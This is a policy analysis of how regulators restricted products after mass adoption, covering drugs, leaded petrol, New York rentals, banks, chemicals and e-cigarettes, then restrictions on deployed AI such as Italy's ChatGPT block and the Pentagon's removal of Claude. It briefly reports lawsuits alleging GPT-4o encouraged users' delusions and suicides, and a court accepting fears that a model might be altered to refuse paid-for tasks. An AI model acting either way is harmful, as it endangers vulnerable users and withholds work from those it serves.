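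Thalidomide was an odd reason for this retrofit, because the drug's problem was safety and the FDA had never approved it. A Senate inquiry into the drug industry had been running since 1959, and the disaster gave the inquiry's supporters the votes for a bill that went well beyond thalidomide.

In 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to make a first assessment of drugs' effectiveness. Thirty panels of six experts read the evidence companies submitted and rated each use of a drug, from effective to ineffective. By 1969 they had reviewed about 3,400 formulations and 16,000 uses. Only 12% of the drugs were effective for everything their makers claimed, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

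The FDA then had to act on the ratings one drug at a time, and companies could ask for a hearing or sue. The American Public Health Association sued the agency over the delay, and in 1972 a judge gave it four years to finish, but the work took twelve. A 1973 Supreme Court ruling helped by letting the FDA refuse a hearing to a company that had no proper trials to present. Without that ruling, a company with no evidence could have kept its drug on sale by asking for a hearing. By 1984 the FDA had finished 98% of the work and judged about a third of the drugs ineffective.

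The rest has dragged on. In May 2026 the FDA published a final decision on a group of hormone tablets whose case file dates from 1976. The agency's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists five open proceedings, including one on amphetamines. Those drugs may stay on the market until the agency decides, so a company with a profitable drug has good reason to prolong its case.

The review was less disruptive than its size suggests. Patients depended heavily on medicines in general, but the FDA could withdraw drugs individually, and patients lost little when it withdrew an ineffective one. The popular products that regulators remove rarely do so little for their users.

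### Lead in petrol

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973. It also made larger petrol stations sell unleaded fuel from 1974, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers were about to fit to new cars. Drivers of older cars could keep buying leaded petrol, and every year more of those cars were scrapped.

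In 1982 the EPA set a limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol and let refiners trade lead credits. A refiner that used less than the limit earned credits for the difference and could sell them to one that used more. For example, a refiner that made a million gallons with 0.9 grams in each could sell credits for 200,000 grams. From 1985 refiners could also bank credits for later. That gave them a reason to cut lead early, since the limit was about to fall to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 grams in January 1986. A ban on lead in fuel for road vehicles followed in 1996.

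The scheme worked better than a court had expected. In January 1983, judges threw out an interim limit for small refiners, partly because they saw little evidence that an untried credit market would develop fast enough, according to ELR's *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983). Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, estimate that trading and banking saved hundreds of millions of dollars compared with similar rules without them, and find that banking also led to lead being removed sooner. However, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the EPA's weak controls over the banked credits.

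Trading also changed the politics. The Reagan administration had promised to relax regulation, and refiners had long fought lead limits. But *Leading the Charge*, a history of the phase-out, finds that refiners who had already invested in making unleaded fuel came to care more about holding their competitors to the same rules than about getting rid of those rules. Small refiners that could not afford new equipment could buy credits instead. Part of the industry therefore supported the EPA, much as Airtel supported Kenya's regulators when they pushed Safaricom to connect M-Pesa to its rivals.

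The effects of phasing out leaded gasoline are unusually well measured. Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline Evidence* includes a 1983 study by Joseph Annest and colleagues, who used a national health survey to track lead in Americans' blood between 1976 and 1980. Average blood lead fell by 37% as refiners cut their lead use by about half. By the survey of 1988 to 1991, it was 78% below its late-1970s level. Some of the later drop came from food companies giving up lead solder in cans. The fall up to 1980 came before any trading, so it was due to the early limits and unleaded fuel.

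EPA (1985) expected its final cut in petrol lead to spare 172,000 children from harm to their health in 1986 alone. By that estimate, a year's delay harmed roughly as many children, and probably more in the early 1970s, when petrol contained much more lead.

### Short-term lets in New York

In 2010, New York State banned most rentals of whole apartments for less than 30 days, but many hosts ignored the ban. City inspectors had to find illegal rentals one by one in private homes. Under Local Law 18, a 2022 city law, rentals are checked at booking instead. Hosts must register with the city, and Airbnb and other booking companies may not process payments for hosts who haven't. The companies began complying in September 2023.

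Short-term rental listings in New York fell sharply after the law took effect. The property site Brick Underground reports nearly 40,000 Airbnb listings beforehand and 3,522 approved hosts by mid-2026. Airbnb's *New report finds NYC's short-term rental law takes toll on outer boroughs* puts the fall in its own listings at about 92%, while CRE Daily's *NYC Short-Term Rentals Still Down 85% Since 2023 Crackdown* puts the market's decline at 85% after three years. UPGO's *The impact of new short-term rental regulations on New York City*, a forecast for an earlier set of rules, predicted a drop of only 46% even with strong enforcement.

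Critics call the law a ban in disguise, which the city denies. The NYC Office of Special Enforcement's *New Yorkers registered to host surpassed 3500 for first time* reports more than 460 new registrations in the year to June 2026, and that 82% of rejected applicants had received detailed instructions and at least 90 days to fix their applications.

It is much less clear whether the law has lowered rents. Airbnb's *NYC sees record rents, hotel rates as short-term rental law continues* reports that Manhattan's median rent rose by 4.1% in the law's first 20 months, to more than $4,000, while the vacancy rate did not change. That is about 2.4% a year, roughly the rate of inflation, and nobody knows how rents would have changed without the law. UPGO expected strong enforcement to return 8,700 homes to the market, about 0.25% of the city's housing. Airbnb says its listings were less than 1% of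 the total. The law could have returned all 8,700 homes without visibly changing the median rent. A better test would compare neighbourhoods that lost many listings with similar ones that lost few.

The city defends its short-term rental law partly by pointing to who benefits. *New Research Supports New York City's Short-Term Rental Laws*, from the NYC Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice, cites a Pratt Center report that found the law mainly helps homeowners in low- and middle-income areas, who can still host legally, at the expense of investors. That may be true regardless of what has happened to rents.

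The law has also survived politically. The hotel workers' union defends it, and most of the guests who now pay more for a room don't vote in New York. In 2015, Uber could rally thousands of angry residents to pressure the mayor, but Airbnb's local supporters were mainly its hosts.

### Banks after 2008

In 2008 several large banks were too big to fail, and governments rescued most of them. The US lost nearly nine million jobs in the recession.

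The reforms that followed took two approaches. One made bank failure less likely by requiring banks to fund more of their business with capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. The international agreement called Basel III raised the core requirement from 2% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, to 7% including a buffer. Regulators phased it in between 2013 and 2019. American banks moved faster, and the average for the largest rose from 5.5% in early 2009 to 11.6% at the end of 2013.

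The other approach was to limit the damage a failure would cause. A 2010 US law requires large banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills", that explain how they could go bankrupt without bringing down the financial system. If regulators reject a plan and the bank does not fix it, they can raise its capital requirement, restrict its growth and eventually make it sell businesses. They rejected the plans of five large banks in April 2016. Only Wells Fargo failed to fix its plan in time, and in December regulators barred it from setting up new foreign banks or buying non-bank companies. It fixed the plan within months. The threat of this penalty was credible because no customer would lose an account. Freezing new sign-ups at Nigeria's payment firms had the same advantage.

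It is harder to say whether the plans would work. Paech's *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* contrasts the improvised response to the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 with the "comparatively orderly" failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, where officials followed procedures they had prepared. That description is a little generous, because the US government had to guarantee all of the bank's deposits over one weekend, including those far above the insured limit. In the same month, Swiss officials had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse, a much bigger bank, but chose instead to pass emergency rules and arrange a takeover by its rival UBS. The capital rules have a measurable result, but nobody has yet wound up one of the world's largest banks according to its plan.

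Where the reforms succeeded, Paech credits governments' willingness to pay for new data systems and skilled supervisors, since the crisis had just shown them the consequences of lacking both.

### Chemicals already in use

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA power over chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk". The agency first had to find out what companies were making, and naming and listing more than 60,000 substances took until the late 1970s, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*. GAO reports that 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the EPA began reviewing new ones in 1979.

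The law required a company to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making or importing a new chemical, but an existing chemical could stay on sale until the EPA built a case against it. Even to order a company to test a chemical, the EPA usually needed evidence that the chemical might be dangerous or that people were widely exposed to it, and often only testing could supply that evidence. Stephenson (2006) told the Senate in *Chemical Regulation* that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 existing chemicals.

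The EPA's 1989 ban on most asbestos products largely failed, although asbestos should have been the easiest chemical to ban because doctors had known for decades that it caused fatal lung disease. The agency spent ten years preparing the ban, and a federal appeals court struck most of it down two years after it was issued. The judges held that the EPA had not shown that a ban was the "least burdensome" way to deal with the risk, which would have required weighing the costs and benefits of every milder option. The EPA did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under the same authority until after Congress rewrote the law.

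Congress did not reform the law until 2016. Yen and Bowers (2021), in *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, attribute the reform partly to long-standing concerns that the EPA could not get enough information or control dangerous chemicals. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement, made it easier for the EPA to order testing, and set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals. But the EPA must still show that an existing chemical poses an unreasonable risk. It must also keep at least 20 reviews under way at a time, and each lasts about three years, so the minimum is about seven chemicals a year.

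Asbestos was among the first ten chemicals the EPA reviewed under the amended Toxic Substances Control Act. In March 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported, but gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to stop using it. Industry groups challenged the ban in court. In June 2025 the agency said it would reconsider the ban, but in July it said it would defend it instead. Even if the ban survives in full, the last chlorine plants can use asbestos until 2036, sixty years after Congress passed the original Act.

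Lawsuits did more than the Act to get rid of asbestos. American use fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s, largely because sick workers sued and manufacturers stopped using it. But the lawsuits depended on victims being able to link a distinctive disease to a particular material. Someone with a common cancer would find it much harder to identify the chemical responsible.

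### E-cigarettes

E-cigarettes had been on sale in the US for about nine years when the FDA extended its tobacco rules to them in 2016. The rules require a company to show that a new product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health" before selling it. That means weighing the benefit to smokers who might switch to it against the risk that other people, especially teenagers, might start using nicotine. Companies had the burden of proof, as in the drug review, but the result was very different.

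The timetable slipped at once. In 2017 the FDA gave companies years of extra time to apply. A federal court ended that policy in 2019, and the judge's final deadline was 9 September 2020. RTTNews' *FDA takes action on 93 of deemed new tobacco product applications* reports that companies applied for more than 6.5 million products by then, many of them already on the market.

GAO's *Tobacco Products* counts over 25 million applications in 2020 and 2021, compared with just over 1,000 in the previous two years. The figure is so high partly because companies count each combination of flavour, nicotine strength and bottle size as a separate product. One company applied for about 4.5 million. The FDA had rejected or otherwise dealt with most of the backlog by the end of 2025, but almost 132,000 applications were still waiting. Its reviews of tobacco products took 507 days on average between 2018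 and 2025. The law allows 180 days, and the tobacco company Altria (2026) claims in a lawsuit that the FDA has never met this limit.

The FDA announced that it had authorised 45 e-cigarette products by May 2026. It has since added a few more, including Juul2 in August, CBS News reports in *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says* (2026). Koplow (2026) says in *CTP Acting Director Statement* that the FDA has acted on applications for nearly 27 million tobacco products in five years. Most of these were e-cigarettes, so roughly one in several hundred thousand has been authorised.

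Most e-cigarettes people buy are not on the authorised list. GAO's *Combating Illicit Substances* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 6,000 e-cigarette products on sale in June 2024. Burr (2026), in *Adult smokers deserve legal choices. The FDA is blocking them*, puts the illicit share of the market at 86%. Burr is a former senator from North Carolina, the largest tobacco-growing state in the US, but public health campaigners describe the market similarly. According to Truth Initiative's *The majority of e-cigarettes on the market are illegal*, nearly all the unauthorised products are flavoured disposables, and the amount of nicotine sold in e-cigarettes rose by 249% between 2020 and 2024.

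The government has done little to remove these e-cigarettes. GAO found that the Justice Department took 88 enforcement actions in four years, and that 50 of those only added a seller to a public list of offenders. Officials seized three million e-cigarettes in one operation in 2024. But many small importers bring in the products, which are mostly made in China, and thousands of shops sell them.

The rules have since loosened. In May 2026, FDA's *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026) acknowledged that the agency "lacks the resources" to pursue every unauthorised product. The agency will now generally leave a product alone if its application has passed the early checks and is awaiting a decision, so a company can benefit from a slow review, as with the drugs in open proceedings. The change surprised senior officials in the agency's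 tobacco centre, according to AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026).

In August the appeals court that had struck down the asbestos ban threw out the FDA's rejection of many flavoured e-cigarettes. The court held that the agency should have gone through formal rulemaking before requiring evidence that these products helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones did, according to Law.co's *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA* (2026). *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the decision covered more than 1.2 million products. A month later the FDA announced that it intended to replace its application system, citing the "widespread development of an illicit and unregulated market" (FDA, 2026).

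Burr and Altria blame slow reviews for the illegal market. They have a point, because a shop owner with few legal products to sell has a reason to stock illegal ones. But faster decisions alone would probably not have ended the illegal trade. Until 2026 nearly everything the FDA authorised was tobacco or menthol flavoured. In a 2025 survey, two-thirds of the school students who vaped mostly used disposables, which usually come in sweet flavours. The FDA could have ended the illegal trade by authorising those flavours, but that would have defeated much of the purpose of the review.

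The FDA's review, through its warnings and rejections, may have helped reduce vaping among high school students. The share who vape fell from 27.5% in 2019 to 7.8% in 2024, though the pandemic and a higher legal age for buying tobacco may also have contributed.

### What separates the successes from the failures

| Retrofit | Who had to make the case | Where officials could enforce it | Substitute for users |
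|---|---|---|---|
| Drug review | Manufacturers | Known manufacturers | Often another drug |
| Leaded petrol | EPA, with a low bar | A few hundred refineries | Unleaded petrol |
| New York lets | Hosts | Booking companies | Hotels, at a higher price |
| Bank reform | Banks | Large banks already under supervision | None needed, since service continued |
| Chemicals | EPA, with a high bar | Known manufacturers | Varied by chemical |
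| E-cigarettes | Manufacturers | Thousands of shops and importers | Few legal products in popular flavours |

Putting the burden of proof on companies helps, because delay in producing evidence then counts against them. The EPA carried the burden for both leaded petrol and asbestos, and it won on petrol because it had less to prove. In 1976 a court let the agency limit lead on the basis of a significant risk, without certain proof of harm, whereas the judges in the asbestos case wanted it to work out the cost of every milder alternative. E-cigarette companies had the burden of proof, but this made little difference because many could keep selling without proving anything.

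The e-cigarette rules lacked a small number of firms through which officials could enforce them. New York had the same problem when its inspectors were looking for individual hosts, and the number of illegal lets fell only after the city made a handful of booking companies responsible. This evidence suggests that a safety rule imposed after mass adoption needs both a small number of firms through which to enforce it and a realistic standard of proof, which the chemicals law lacked.

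Fixed dates also seem to matter, if someone enforces them. Refiners knew the lead limit months in advance, and banks knew their new rules years in advance. The drug review sped up after a court set a deadline, even though the FDA missed it. By contrast, the chemicals law had no timetable for existing chemicals until 2016, and the FDA repeatedly moved its dates for e-cigarettes.

Disasters helped start the drug review and the bank reforms, but not the lead phase-out or New York's law. Without a disaster, regulators needed other support, such as from refiners that had invested in unleaded fuel or a hotel union that wanted to protect its members' jobs. Disasters may do more to get laws passed than enforced, since the drug review was still unfinished two decades after thalidomide.

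These conclusions need caution because writers on regulation usually choose these four successes for their outcome. Any group of successes will have things in common, but failures may share them just as often. India's 30% cap on payment apps, for example, had a fixed date, good substitutes and only two large companies to control, and the operator of the payment network could enforce it directly. It has still never taken effect against either company. A fairer test would take every retrofit that a few countries attempted over several decades and count how many succeeded with and without each condition. Nobody has done this for the six cases' conditions together, so they are better used as a checklist than as a formula.

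### What grandfathering protects

Both failures involved grandfathering, which the chemicals law used openly. The law left old chemicals in use and gave them an advantage over new ones, because a company that invented a safer replacement had to submit it for review while the older product stayed on sale.

FDA's *Tobacco Regulation Activities* explains that a tobacco product on sale in the US on 15 February 2007 is not "new", so it needs no authorisation. A later product can also reach the market by being "substantially equivalent" to one of those older ones. The exemption therefore covers many ordinary cigarettes. Smoking kills about 490,000 Americans a year, yet the FDA must review a cigarette that resembles one from 2007 less strictly than an e-cigarette that could help people stop smoking.

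Reviewing e-cigarettes while exempting cigarettes can do a lot of harm. In studies that the FDA reviewed, between 28% and 49% of people using Juul2's menthol pods had completely stopped smoking cigarettes after six weeks, according to Clearing the Air's *FDA authorises JUUL2 as second vape with age-gating technology* (2026). Many of them may have gone back to smoking after that, and the FDA also has to consider teenagers who would never have smoked. Both concerns are reasons to review e-cigarettes carefully, but neither justifies exempting cigarettes.

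The four rules that worked gave existing products more time instead of a permanent exemption. Banks had until 2019 to meet the full capital requirement. Drivers could put leaded petrol in old cars until 1996, when few of those cars were left. Some drugs stayed on sale for decades while the FDA reviewed them, but their makers never had a right to keep selling them. A temporary exemption can still do harm if it lasts long enough for more people to start to depend on the product. Paech sees this risk in the EU's treatment of AI systems deployed before its deadlines.

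### How long the successes took

| Retrofit | Law or first rule | Main result | Harm in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug review | 1962 | 1984 | Patients relied on drugs that did not work |
| Leaded petrol | 1973 | 1986 | Lead damaged the health of many thousands of children a year |
| New York lets | 2010 state ban, 2022 city law | 2023 | Some homes were unavailable to residents, but the effect on rents is disputed |
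| Bank reform | 2010 | 2019 | The worst harm came before the reform, in the 2008 crisis |

These dates make the regulators look faster than they were, because they start with the first rule instead of the first wide use. Americans had been burning leaded petrol for about 50 years before the EPA limited it. Some drugs the FDA judged ineffective had been on sale since the late 1930s.

Late rules also differed in how much of the harm they could undo. An apartment in New York can go back to a long-term tenant within weeks. A patient can switch to a better drug, unless the illness has already become untreatable. Lead does lasting damage to a young child's brain, so children who absorbed it in the 1960s and 1970s gained little from cleaner petrol in 1986.

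## How embedded is frontier AI, and has any restriction on a deployed system held?

More than a billion people use frontier AI, but several companies sell comparable models, so most users could replace the one they have. Most restrictions that governments have placed on deployed AI systems took effect. In 2026 the US Defense Department took about seven months to remove Claude, Anthropic's model, from its systems. Italy's order against ChatGPT lasted four weeks in 2023, and three Asian governments blocked the chatbot Grok for up to three weeks in early 2026. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them stay on city streets. Each of these orders covered one company's product, so they don't show whether a government could restrict frontier AI as a whole.

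### Users, market share, substitutes and government use

AI assistants have far more users than M-Pesa or India's payment apps. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) reported that the Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August. The figures are not comparable, because someone who opens Gemini once a month counts as a monthly user. They also cannot be added together, because many people use both.

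Some people use AI without having chosen an assistant. AI Mode, a conversational version of Google's search engine, had over 1 billion monthly users by July, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). An order restricting the model behind it would also affect people who only wanted to search the web.

ChatGPT's market share looks high but is hard to measure. Earlier in 2026, when ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI said that it had six times the web visits and mobile sessions of the next AI app, and that people spent four times as long on it as on all other AI apps combined. That would give ChatGPT 80% of the time spent on AI apps, not far below M-Pesa's share of mobile money in Kenya. But OpenAI also said that people spent four times as long on ChatGPT as on the second-largest app alone, and both claims can be true only if people spend almost no time on any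 other AI app. The figures also leave out the AI that companies build into their own software.

A large share matters less here than it did in Kenya, because a ChatGPT user can ask Gemini or Claude the same question without anyone else having to switch. When the Defense Department dropped Claude, it found replacements from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so firms can also download these models and use them on their own machines.

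Changing models takes a firm longer than it takes an individual. Redirecting a program's requests to another supplier may be a small job, but engineers then have to rewrite instructions tuned to the old model, repeat their tests and check the new supplier's security. The work grows with the number of systems that use the model. OpenAI's models reach more than two million businesses, CTV News reported, but that figure doesn't show how many just use ChatGPT to draft emails and how many couldn't run their customer service without it.

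Governments use AI widely too. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, a US military portal, at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). One official described an order that staff run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The order was partly meant to make people learn the skill, but it will also get them used to having the tool.

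### How much of this use is dependence?

Another official in the same report pays for Claude at home and can use it to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The government's version lacks features such as software agents and access to email. The official uses AI heavily but doesn't depend on it much, because the work still gets done without those features, only more slowly. The agency would become dependent if it cut staff because the job now took 20 minutes, since nobody would then have four hours to spare for it.

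Service outages offer one way to measure dependence on AI, because users lose access unexpectedly. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that share trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies that had just released news. This suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news and traded less without it. But outages usually last only hours, so investors can wait them out with little loss, and their response doesn't show what would happen over a month.

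*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms already used AI. Outside suppliers provided a third of the applications, up from 17% two years earlier. Firms rated only 16% of their applications as highly important to the business and 62% as of low importance. The three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of the model suppliers that firms named, while the three most common cloud suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud suppliers named. A bank might therefore find it easier to change its model than its cloud supplier.

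The survey is two years old, a long time in AI, and it covered older kinds of machine learning as well as frontier models. European supervisors have published similar evidence. In November 2025, they released their first list of critical technology suppliers under DORA, the EU law on financial firms' technology. The 19 companies on it include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Many banks reach AI models through those cloud businesses, so the list may indirectly reflect some dependence on AI.

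### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

Italy lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, longer than in any outage. On 30 March its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, saying that the company had no legal basis for training on such data, did not check users' ages and had recently leaked some users' details. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy information, a form people could use to object to training on their data, and a question about users' ages.

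Substitutes were scarce then. Google's chatbot had not launched in Italy, though Microsoft's Bing offered a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the coding output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians showed more interest in virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of Tor, which also hides a user's location. The quick recovery may mean that programmers managed without ChatGPT or that they found a way back to it.

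The finding that output halved is uncertain, because the result changed when Kreitmeir and Raschky enlarged the sample to over 36,000 users for *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but the quantity and quality of less experienced programmers' output rose for a short time. Beginners may have been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. The study also covers a weaker model than today's, four months after its launch, so we can infer little from it about programmers who now hand whole tasks to AI.

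The order got OpenAI to make changes, mostly small ones that didn't require rebuilding the model. Italy was also one modest market among many, so OpenAI could have stayed out, and the authority had little to offer except letting the company return.

### The Defense Department removes Claude

Claude's removal from the US military is a better test of dependence on one model, because other systems had been running on Claude. But the department was acting as a customer rather than a regulator, and the public could use Claude throughout. Unlike in a typical safety dispute, the company wanted limits on its product and the government wanted them removed.

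Under a July 2025 contract, Anthropic's Claude became the first frontier model approved for the US government's classified networks, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to the later court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused on 26 February.

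On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

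By allowing a phase-out period, the department admitted that it depended on Claude. Fortune (2026) described Claude as already widely embedded in military and national security platforms. The department was calling Claude a danger to national security while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, a contradiction that Anthropic's lawyers raised in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act against the company, which would have implied that its product was essential. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the order.

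The department found a new supplier much faster than it could move the work. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours, Scientific American reports. In mid-March the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic tools in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90% of the work had moved. The work on Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that sorts and analyses intelligence, had moved months earlier.

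The BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Claude. The removal took just over seven months and finished about a month late. The delay occurred because Claude was in several different systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's story.

It is hard to know what the military lost, because nobody independent has published a comparison of Anthropic's AI and its replacements. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the change had no operational impact. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found Grok far faster. Both men had reason to say the change went well, since Michael had led the failed talks with Anthropic and Palantir had a contract to protect. Still, a serious loss during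 a war would have been difficult to hide, and the department would probably have extended the deadline by more than a month if the replacements had been useless.

The courts gave Anthropic less protection than Uber got in London, where Uber kept operating during its appeals. The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, so there were two cases. In late March a federal judge in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction in one. After that, agencies outside the department could still use Claude, according to MeriTalk. But on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war. The removal therefore continued during the litigation.

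In August the San Francisco judge ruled that the designation before her was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But on 25 September the Washington court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. The majority accepted the department's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not carry out tasks the department thought it had paid for (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

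Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials support the request and argue that the ruling would let any administration punish a contractor that falls out of favour, as Vincent (2026) reported for the defence news site DefenseScoop on 21 October. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The department has already moved its work elsewhere and would have no obvious reason to move it back even if Anthropic wins.

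The order held as a restriction, but it never got Anthropic to give up its two limits. According to Scientific American, OpenAI at first accepted the department's terms but added limits on surveillance after protests inside and outside the company. The department found it easier to change suppliers than to get everything it wanted from the new one.

Michael now calls it a mistake that the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of the dispute. Now that the department has several suppliers, it could probably drop any one of them faster next time. Having more suppliers does not reduce its dependence on AI in general, which may well be growing as more of its staff use the new tools.

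### Grok and GPT-4o

In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. The Philippines and Malaysia restored access later that month, and Indonesia on 1 February, after the company promised safeguards. Users had plenty of other chatbots and could also get round the blocks with a VPN, as Italians had done in 2023.

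The blocks ended when the company changed its conduct, but how much they contributed to that change is hard to tell. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California were investigating Grok at the same time, and the company had started to limit its image tools within days of the first block. The three governments were also asking for a change that was easy to make. Most Grok users had no interest in undressing strangers in images, so the company could remove that function and keep nearly all of its users.

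The clearest case of user resistance came after a company's decision rather than a government's. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT without notice. The new model did better on OpenAI's own tests, but many users wanted the old one because they liked its warmer manner, and some thought of it as a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

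OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which could be several hundred thousand people. That figure understates demand because free users couldn't choose the model. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

The August protest kept GPT-4o available for another six months. It succeeded partly because OpenAI could easily satisfy the protesters by putting an old model back on a menu. A regulator with evidence of harm would have had more reason to refuse. Lawsuits filed in November 2025 alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged users' delusions and suicides. If those claims are right, some of the people most attached to the model were also those it put most at risk.

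### Waymo on the freeway

California's order against Waymo shows how a regulator can restrict one use of an AI system and leave the rest alone. On 11 November 2026 the state barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway trips across the country. Its cars run on AI built for driving, not on a general-purpose model, so they are not frontier AI in the usual sense.

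A week later, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). A passenger who needs the freeway can take a taxi or accept a slower route. A complete ban would have been harder to defend, because sending all of Waymo's passengers back to human drivers might have caused more injuries than it prevented. In Waymo's own analysis of 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

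California could set this limit because anyone can see whether a car is on a freeway. Forbidding one use of a chatbot is harder because the company has to recognise the forbidden request among millions of others, and users will reword it until something works.

### Which kind of embedding is strongest?

| System | Who restricted it | Substitutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data protection authority | Few | Held for four weeks, with some evasion, then lifted after changes |
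| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI itself | GPT-5 and rival chatbots | Reversed within days, but OpenAI retired the model six months later |
| Grok, January 2026 | Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Many | Held for up to three weeks, then lifted after promises |
| Claude in the US military, 2026 | Defense Department | Models from three other companies | Completed about a month late, with a court challenge pending |
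| Waymo on freeways, November 2026 | California | City streets and human drivers | Waymo complied and paused freeway trips elsewhere too |

Technical dependence is currently the strongest obstacle to restricting a single model. The Defense Department had the money, the legal authority and willing suppliers, but it still needed seven months because other software relied on Claude. A hospital or tax office with fewer engineers could need longer. Technical dependence is also the easiest obstacle to reduce, because engineers can remove it given enough time.

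The economic obstacle to switching suppliers looks weak. OpenAI was ready to take over Anthropic's contract on the day the government cancelled it, and no company dominates AI the way Safaricom dominates mobile money in Kenya. The political obstacle is real, since users forced OpenAI to back down over GPT-4o, but none of the public authorities in the table dropped an order because of protests. That may be because their orders were short or narrow, or left people with alternatives. No government has yet tried to take ChatGPT away from people who have relied on it for years.

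An order against frontier AI in general would remove the substitutes too, so in the simple model of when a threat is believable, the share of users unable to switch would rise from a small fraction to nearly all of them. The economic obstacle would then probably be the largest one. Firms would have to go back to doing the work by hand, and the official's 20-minute task would take four hours again. The damage would depend on how many employers have kept enough people to do the work the old way, which neither user counts nor the financial surveys measure.

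## Are the rules for frontier AI arriving before or after adoption?

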